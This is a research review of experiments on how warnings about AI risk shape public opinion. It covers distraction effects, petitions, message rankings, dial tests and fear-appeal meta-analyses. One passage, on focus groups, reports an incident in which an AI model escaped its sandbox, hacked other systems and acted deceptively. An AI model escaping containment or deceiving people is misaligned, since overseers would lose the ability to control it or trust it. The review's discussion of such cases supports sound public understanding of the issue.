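Critics of extinction warnings suspect that stories about a future catastrophe distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to search the results for a chance finding.

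Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. The first experiment took place in the United States in February 2024, the second in the United States and the United Kingdom that May, and the third in the United States in June.

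Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose by 0.18 points.

One result suggested that headlines about existential risk distract readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was small, insignificant and in the opposite direction. The second experiment's result was probably due to chance, though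 a slight distraction effect remains possible.

People seem able to worry about more than one danger from AI, much as they can support more than one policy. Governments and newspapers may be less flexible. For example, a minister who worries about both extinction and bias might have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the findings do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

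Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, but the main text of their article reports only how people judged the risks.

### From worry to support for regulation

In a national survey experiment reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some people a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence. Support was 59% among people who read a sentence promising that AI would improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A single sentence about AI's dangers or benefits evidently does little to change support for developing it.

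Longer texts had larger effects in an American experiment from May 2024. Participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The risk article covered everyday subjects such as jobs, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. Its readers' support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower than the control group's on a seven-point scale, but their belief that the federal government should regulate AI was only 0.21 points higher. The benefits article increased support for development by 0.24 points without reducing support for regulation.

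The gap between 0.67 and 0.21 fits the idea that a message can change opinions about AI more easily than opinions about policy. Many people may also have favored regulation already, which would leave less room for an increase. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management.

The exact figures from the 2024 experiment are less certain because of how it excluded participants. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but the control group had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, and the article groups had 829 and 877. If impatient people think differently about AI, removing them from only the article groups undoes part of the benefit of random assignment, and the measured effects may partly reflect who stayed in the study.

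Information about risks can also raise support for a rule without making people much more willing to hold back alone. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment in which some parents received information about the risks of children using AI in education. Parents initially thought, on average, that AI was good for quantitative reasoning, but those who read the information then thought, on average, that unrestricted use would harm such skills in the long run. Their own demand for AI tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose.

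This resembles the assurance game. A parent may think that every child would be better off with less AI and still worry about their own child falling behind classmates. But a school or government can impose a rule on every family, while no authority can impose one on the United States and China. Parents' support for a common rule is therefore at best weak evidence of support for a treaty.

### From support to signing a petition

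*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed, reports the largest of these experiments, which also looked at action. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic (more productivity and new jobs), pessimistic (fewer jobs and worse conditions) or balanced. Each statement ended with a promise of matching policies. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, so the statements got more attention than most real messages do.

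In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced statement by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. Respondents could then say whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, also optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. About 45% of the control group said they would.

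The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 points, and the balanced statement reduced it by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because only the statements that included good news discouraged people from signing. The pessimistic statement did increase support for government action by 6.7 points, but a campaign that looked only at that increase would have overestimated what its message could achieve.

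Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on the website. Battiston and colleagues could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment measured the statements' effect only on intentions. The survey's layout may explain some of the gap, since the polling company allowed the link to the petition only at the end.

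When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. The smaller follow-up could have missed a faint effect, and both Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between. Still, reading one statement once seems unlikely to change a voter's views for long, and real campaigns rely on repetition.

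These findings concern jobs, not catastrophe, and none of the nine policies offered to respondents was an international agreement. A warning that AI could kill everyone might motivate people more than a warning about wages, or it might make them feel that a petition is pointless.

### Three small pilots and the problem of statistical power

Three pilot studies came closer to the subject, though with very few participants. In one of them, 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a major topic, estimated the chance that the United States and China would take various cooperative steps in the next hundred years. Before estimating, about half imagined being the American president during a crisis. In the scenario, a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China intends to give it control of the Chinese military within days or weeks, and the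 president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike.

Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorized the strike. The same group also gave higher estimates for all four forms of cooperation:

| Step by the United States and China | No scenario | Crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
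| Robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved to a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, which means that a difference at least this large would appear 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect. But the participants were forecasting cooperation, not saying whether they supported it. A person who doesn't want a pause might still expect one because a crisis would frighten both governments. The forecasts are still somewhat relevant, because in an assurance game each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

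The other two pilots, with 39 and 40 people in the United States, did ask about support for cooperation. One led participants step by step to consider whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and the other used a crisis scenario like the one above. Neither had a significant effect on attitudes toward cooperation. In the crisis pilot, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike, yet the two groups did not differ detectably in their support for cooperation. As in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, greater belligerence did not necessarily mean less support for cooperation.

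It would be a mistake to conclude from the insignificant results that such messages don't work. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They express the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread around the average. With two groups of n people each and the usual 5% test, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about:

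2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result must reach to count as significant, and 0.84, the extra number needed for 80% of results to be significant. With 20 people in each group, the smallest effect that would be significant 80% of the time is 0.89 standard deviations. On Zhang and Dafoe's question about military investment, an effect that large would be about one point, enough to move the average answer from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree." The war-risk ending had an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations.

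| Study | Approximate number per group | Smallest effect with 80% power, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Each pilot | 20 | 0.89 |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 500 | 0.18 |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | 1,200 | 0.11 |
| Battiston and colleagues | 2,700 | 0.08 |

If the true effect of a crisis scenario were 0.15 standard deviations, a pilot study with 20 people per group would detect it only about 8% of the time. The same test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the pilot would be almost useless for telling the two situations apart. Reaching 80% power would take about 700 people per group.

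Low power also makes positive results misleading. With 20 people per group, an estimated effect has to be at least 0.62 standard deviations to count as significant. If the real effect is 0.15, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least four times too large. The p-value of 0.040 in the forecasting pilot is a reason to run a bigger study, but the increases of 5 to 9 points in its table are unreliable estimates of what that study would find.

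Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was also too small for some purposes. The common-humanity ending raised the average score for cooperation by about 0.04 points, or roughly 0.04 standard deviations. An effect that small might still matter in a campaign that reached millions of people, but detecting it reliably would take thousands of respondents in each group.

### Testing deadlines and combined messages

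Few experiments have varied how soon people are told to expect the effects of AI. In one by Choi (2023), people who read that AI's effects were near saw greater risks than people who read that they were distant, but not greater benefits. That supports the idea that imminence raises worry. It doesn't establish whether a message like "superintelligence in two years" makes people favor a treaty, give up on one or want to win the race.

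Zhang and Dafoe also varied a time frame, in a question about whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. The question specified 10, 20 or 50 years, or no time frame, and the answers did not differ significantly. Respondents already expected AI to advance quickly. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. A message that advanced AI is coming soon may not be new to such people, and could have more effect on those who expect it to take decades.

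It is difficult to isolate the effect of urgency using real warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose excerpt presents a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that does not mention existential risk, was the baseline. Even if Aschenbrenner's readers reacted differently from Russell's, the scenario's timing would be only one possible reason, because the texts also differ in author, style and argument.

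No published experiment appears to have varied urgency and cooperation separately in the same test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which had 1,063 respondents, was designed to rank finished messages. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study varied the features of regulation, not warnings.

The missing experiment would need four groups, which would read an urgency message, a cooperation message, both or neither. In the invented survey described earlier, support for a treaty with China was 40% in the control group, 38% after the urgency message and 47% after the cooperation message. Suppose a new group read both messages and 52% supported the treaty. Urgency would then lower support by 2 points on its own but raise it by 5 points when added to the cooperation message. The 7-point difference between these effects is called an interaction, and it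 would mean that urgency increases support for a treaty only when people also read the cooperation message.

Researchers could easily miss an interaction of that size. All four groups contribute random error to the estimate, so a study would need about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. This is feasible, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed nearly twice as many. The messages would need to have the same speaker and similar length, and the survey would need to ask separately about domestic rules, a treaty and a national program to build AI faster. Otherwise, researchers could again find that a message worked without knowing which part of it worked, or for which policy.

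## Message tests without a control group

Campaigns often choose a message by asking people to rank several, watching a focus group react to a script, or asking an audience whether its views have changed. They rarely run a randomized experiment first. The more common tests are quick and cheap, and they usually cover the wording the campaign wants to use. But without a comparable group that saw no message, campaigns cannot easily tell how much any message changed people's views.

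### Picking the best and worst of four messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

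This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, gets a lot of information from two clicks. If someone sees messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst, we know which message they prefer in every pair except children and inequality, or five of the six possible pairs. People also can't give every message top marks, as they can on an ordinary rating scale.

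Suppose 100 people see those four messages. A simple score for each message is the number of people who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst. The last two columns of this invented example give two possible sets of treatment effects on support for safety rules, in percentage points.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Effect on support, case A | Effect on support, case B |
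|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 | +9 | +1 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 | +8 | 0 |
| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −15 | +7 | −1 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 | +6 | −2 |

The scores add up to zero because every "best" comes with a "worst," so some messages must score badly even if all four are excellent. A MaxDiff test could produce the same scores in case A, where the extinction message is strong but up against stronger ones, and in case B, where it backfires.

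In the real test, messages about jobs and children scored highest. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking can't establish their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public," because a theme can rank last and still have an effect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk raised readers' estimates of the danger compared with a control group. The ranking better supports the narrower conclusion that a campaign with room for only one message would probably find a more popular one than extinction.

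The test also doesn't show that urgency messages in general do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk, the losing theme, as a diffuse or long-term threat, while people can already see AI affecting jobs and children. The winning themes were therefore less severe but closer. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a severe danger, did better than those about extinction, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. If anything, the results favor imminence over severity, although the winning themes were also more concrete and personal. The researchers suggest that people shut out reminders of death, but participants may have found extinction hard to believe.

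Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme. One mental health message, a one-line story about a chatbot therapist, scored so low that leaving it out would have raised the theme's average to about zero, the midpoint of the scale. Other messages about extinction might likewise have scored higher or lower than the three tested.

People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

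None of the six themes was international cooperation or rivalry with China, so the test provides no direct evidence about the suspected trade-off. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots. One country could adopt all of these measures alone, and a parent who wants safer chatbots may have no opinion about a treaty with China.

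### Rating a script moment by moment

In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers see the average as a moving line, so they can find the sentence where listeners lost interest or stopped believing the speaker. A discussion afterwards can help explain why.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first took place on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second on August 13 and 20. The pro-safety script began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, went on to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

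In July, the script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox," an isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

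This result is plausible and fits the success of concrete themes in the MaxDiff test. But the Hugging Face account was not the only change. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. There had also been a few more weeks of AI news by August, though coverage of the incident can't have affected the many participants who hadn't heard of it. To isolate the account's effect, Engagious would have needed to randomly assign participants, during the same period, to hear the same script with or without it.

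The account made the danger more believable, but it isn't clear that it changed anyone's policy views. The script proposed six measures:

- Department of Energy tests of AI systems for risks
- mandatory reports from AI laboratories about incidents of concern
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
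- more say for citizens over data centers

Participants in the first round already supported the measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious doesn't report that support rose in the second round. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation." Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

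None of the six measures was an international agreement, and supporters of a race message could also favor export controls. Yet some conservative men raised the concern themselves that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their position resembles that of a government in an assurance game. For such people, distrust of China may be a reason to want a binding treaty rather than to race.

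Still, "most" of "some" men in a few focus groups could be a handful of people, and one confident speaker can influence everyone else in the room. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores, so readers can't check its claim that the Hugging Face account had a "sizable persuasive effect." It doesn't name a client either, but it calls a rival script about the benefits of AI the "opposition script," which suggests that whoever paid for the work favored regulation.

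### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Another common test is to ask an audience the same questions before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

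In anonymous surveys, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by only one. In total, 54 people kept the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 moved up and none moved down. None of the 10 self-described experts moved up, and 2 moved down.

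The event probably changed some people's answers. Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers with the ones they gave about an hour earlier, so outside news is an unlikely explanation. It is much less clear that the same talk would have a similar effect on the general public, because the audience chose to come. This self-selection can make a message look more persuasive than it would be among people who would normally ignore it. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. After the talk, 96% of the matched attendees agreed.

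Selection may have continued during the evening. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 had no matching second survey. If some of those 40 left because the talk bored or annoyed them, the results from the remaining 89 would make the talk look more successful than it was.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. At Harvard, people saw the same question again just after hearing a speaker argue that the danger was very high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares, who was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, also had a stake in the result. The survey didn't ask about any particular law or treaty.

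Demand effects are a bigger problem when researchers ask people to report how their own views changed. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four randomly assigned texts about AI risk. He then asked whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their views on federal regulation of AI. He reports that 79% became more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation, and concludes that public opinion on AI risk is very easy to influence.

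The answer options make these figures hard to interpret. Readers could report less concern, no change, or slightly, moderately or much more concern, so a random answer would have a 60% chance of indicating more concern. Wilson scored the options from −1 to 3, which means random answers would average 1. The actual averages were clearly higher, at 1.50 for concern and 1.70 for regulation, but comparing them with zero overestimates the effect.

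Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had heard him talk about AI risks for months and had an obvious reason to answer favorably. The other 80 were strangers paid to take part through Prolific, a research website, but they too could easily guess what answer he hoped for.

Wilson assigned the texts at random, so he could fairly compare them with each other. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation. A story about humanity gradually losing control of AI had the highest average on both questions. In the story, a character objects that regulating American companies would let other countries catch up, but 24 of the 25 readers still said that they had become more supportive of regulation. Nobody read the story without this argument for racing, so the pilot can't show whether the argument reduced the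 story's effect.

### Whether ratings predict persuasion

Rankings and ratings would still be useful if the messages that people judge most persuasive were also the ones that changed the most minds. Older research gives only indirect support for this. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude toward what it recommended. That correlation describes differences between people, so it doesn't show whether the higher-rated of two messages changes more minds, which is what a campaign needs to know.

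In the following invented example, three people read a message about jobs and three others read one about cooperation. Each person rates their message and then their own support for a treaty, both from 0 to 10.

| Message | Ratings of the message | Average | Support for a treaty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 7, 5, 3 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 7, 5, 3 | 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |

People who rate their message highly also tend to support a treaty, with a correlation of 0.83 across all six readers. A strong correlation can arise simply because people who already want limits on AI approve of most warnings about it. The jobs message has the higher rating, but readers of the cooperation message are more supportive of the treaty, so a campaign that went by the ratings would choose the wrong message.

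In 151 comparisons between two messages, the one with the better rating was also the more persuasive one 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Ratings are therefore a weak basis for discarding a theme like existential risk, though some researchers still defend them as a way to screen messages.

A similar problem arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated many short messages, several of them as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned other people to see one of four messages. All four increased intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but despite the earlier ratings, none consistently did better than a standard public health message across three studies.

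Professional experience may not help much either. Kalla, Broockman and colleagues asked political practitioners and laypeople to predict which messages would be more persuasive on subjects such as legalizing marijuana and border security. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* reports that both groups did barely better than chance, and that the practitioners were no more accurate than the laypeople. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople, but all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had. The first study is closer to campaigning on AI policy, but both are reasons to distrust confident claims about what the public will respond to.

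A better test randomly assigns people to messages and measures their views of the policy rather than of the message. It may not need to track behavior. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The finding covers only which message does better, not how large its effect is.

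Advocacy research on AI can include a control group. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, describes three online experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read a short message or none, then measured outcomes such as support for policies to prevent harm from AI. The messages were about what AI is and the bias in it, not catastrophe or cooperation, but the same design would work for those subjects.

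Even this design doesn't show whether a message works because of its particular argument or because any text about AI would have a similar effect. The COVID-19 messages, for example, all did better than no message. Adding a group that reads a plain, standard text about AI would help distinguish these explanations.

The differences between messages are also usually small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) found that choosing one kind of message over another typically had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. By the power formula in the previous section, a study would need about 390 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The kind of message that was more persuasive on average was also not consistently more persuasive, so a campaign for an AI treaty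 can't rely on an average result for "urgency" or "cooperation" and would do better to test its own wording.

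## Experiments on urgent messages about health and climate

Most urgency messages about AI are fear appeals, which describe a threat to make people act against it. Psychologists have tested fear appeals about smoking, cancer, dangerous driving and other hazards for more than sixty years. They still disagree about how well these appeals work, and much of the disagreement is about whether they work on people who don't believe they can do anything about the threat.

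### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which a person who hears a warning goes through these steps:

1. The listener judges the threat, which depends on how severe it would be and how likely it is to affect them personally. Someone who finds it trivial or remote stops paying attention.
2. A frightened listener then judges efficacy, or whether the proposed action would work and can be carried out. Witte distinguishes response efficacy ("the vaccine prevents the disease") from self-efficacy ("I can get to the clinic").
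3. If efficacy seems high, the listener acts against the danger. If it seems low, the listener tries to get rid of the fear instead, for example by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulative.

A more frightening message can therefore help or hurt, depending on the second judgment. Here is an invented AI warning, without and with a concrete remedy:

- Without: "Companies are building AI that nobody knows how to control. It could kill you and everyone you know within a few years."
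- With: The same two sentences, followed by "In March the Senate will vote on a bill to stop companies from training these systems until they can show that they are safe. The vote will be close, and senators count the calls they get. A call takes two minutes, and here is the number."

Readers who believe the first version are afraid but have no way to act on it. According to the model, many will decide the warning is science fiction or stop reading about AI. Readers of the second version know they can make the call and have some reason to think it would matter, though they may still doubt that an American law would help if China carried on.

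Readers have to believe even more to expect a treaty to work. Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance that public pressure would lead the government to propose one, a 50% chance that China would sign, and a 50% chance that both countries would then keep to it. The reader would give the remedy a 5% chance of working, and that doesn't account for how much one phone call adds to public pressure. Someone who reads about tetanus only has to believe that the injection works and that they can get one.

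In the model's terms, a cooperation message can supply the efficacy that an urgency message lacks, provided it assures people that the other side would comply. But a race message also offers a remedy, one that a country can carry out alone. If frightened people prefer whatever seems most feasible, some may choose racing because they think a treaty is hopeless rather than undesirable. This is an inference from the model, which Witte developed to explain responses to a single recommendation.

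### What fear appeals achieve

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015). *Appealing to Fear* combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a message designed to frighten them with people who saw a less frightening message or none. The researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior into one figure for each sample.

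The overall effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If people's answers follow a bell curve, this means that the average person who saw a fear appeal was closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect varied with the message and the audience:

| Messages or samples | Number of samples | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
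|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Severity and personal risk both stressed | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Only severity stressed | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| One-time action recommended | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Repeated action recommended | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
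| University students | 145 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| General population | 45 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 |

Messages with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of messages without them, as the model would suggest. But messages without them still had a positive effect on average, which contradicts the stronger prediction that such messages backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

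That conclusion is about averages for whole categories of messages, and results within the categories varied far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a rough calculation from the published figures puts about a quarter of them below zero, though some of the spread probably comes from differences in how researchers ran their studies. Still, campaigners can't assume that their own frightening message is safe just because fear appeals work on average.

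A single experiment is a poor guide to which messages will fail. In Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 standard deviations among 22 people when efficacy was low and 1.40 among another 22 when it was high, as Witte's model predicts. But when Wurtele and Maddux tested messages about exercise, the effect was 1.42 with no efficacy statement and −0.11 with a statement that people were capable of exercising. The groups were so small that either result could be largely chance.

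The pooled comparisons are more reliable, but researchers did not randomly assign efficacy statements across the 248 samples. Studies that used these statements may also have covered easier behaviors or had better-written messages. The comparison between one-time and repeated actions has the same problem. If that difference is real, it should be easier to persuade people to sign a petition than to keep campaigning for years, which a treaty would probably require.

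Raising fear above a moderate level also brought no further benefit. In 21 samples that compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, the average difference was −0.05 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). An AI campaigner who has already described a catastrophe may gain little from making the description more frightening.

In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages increased it by 1.00 standard deviation but changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by only 0.30. Most of the studies measured outcomes on the same day as the message, so they are better evidence of a first reaction than of a lasting change.

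### The dispute about efficacy

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behavior. Only six qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and greater efficacy changed behavior only when the threat was high (by 0.71 standard deviations).

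This is a better test of Witte's model because it compares all four combinations of high and low threat and efficacy within the same experiments. But six studies can easily miss a modest effect, so they don't prove that threats are useless when efficacy is low, and finding no effect doesn't show that a message backfires.

The two meta-analyses agree more about behavior than their conclusions suggest. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but the confidence interval for their effect on behavior included zero (−0.08 to 0.42). When messages stressed both severity and personal risk, the interval for behavior was 0.24 to 0.63. An AI warning that describes the end of humanity but says nothing about the listener's own life or what to do next resembles the severity-only messages, so it may change attitudes and intentions more than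 behavior.

More recent pooled evidence on behavior suggests that the kind of efficacy a message stresses matters. Fear appeals worked about equally well whether or not they told people they were capable of the recommended action. Most people already know they can phone a senator or sign a petition, so an AI campaign might do better to explain why doing so would help.

Leaving out an efficacy statement is also different from convincing people that nothing can be done. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about smoking already knows that people can quit and that quitting helps, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. Few people who read about superintelligence have a comparable remedy in mind. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements may overestimate the effect of such messages about AI, because readers of many of the messages studied already knew a remedy.

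### Whether people shut out reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose ranking placed existential risk last among six themes, offer a different explanation for why extinction warnings fail. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, so a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch their attention and then make them defensive. They suggest that much of the population may be inherently unable to engage with such messages.

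Their argument relies on terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by defending their self-esteem and their culture's worldview. They cite research on reluctance to discuss death in cancer care, and advertising research in which reminders of death made people more resistant to change. None of this research tested warnings about AI.

Tannenbaum and colleagues could test several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals because 89 of their samples used messages containing the word "death." The theory predicts, for example, that mentioning death makes a message more effective if it recommends something good for self-esteem, such as dieting, and less effective if it asks people to give up something they take pride in. The results did not support either prediction, or the prediction that messages about death work better after a delay, once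 people's immediate defenses have relaxed.

One result gives Trippenbach and colleagues some support. When researchers measured outcomes on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat such a difference as unproven because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but that rule is stricter than the usual test. The gap of 0.18 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so it would normally count as significant, though it is one of many possible comparisons. Messages about death may also have had a smaller effect because they covered harder subjects. Even if mentioning death did weaken the messages, they still worked on average, which doesn't fit the claim that people cannot engage with them.

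The theory itself has also lost support. Burke and colleagues estimated in 2010 that reminders of death affect people by an average of 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt by 21 American laboratories to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments with more than 2,200 participants. Some participants thought about their own death, and others about a neutral subject. All then compared the writer of a pro-American essay with the writer of an anti-American one. The theory predicts that thinking about death makes people favor the pro-American writer more strongly.

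About half the laboratories designed their own version of the experiment, and the others followed instructions developed with the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. The final estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

Three defenders of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, replied in 2020 that the project had not followed its own plan, which they said required at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory. When they kept only the laboratories that met this requirement, the effect was significant.

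To see how much such choices mattered, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues analyzed the data under 45 combinations of rules for which laboratories and participants to include (*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*). They used Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the absence of an effect instead of just failing to find one. Most of their analyses favored no effect. The reply therefore shows that one defensible choice produces a positive result, but not that this choice is the right one.

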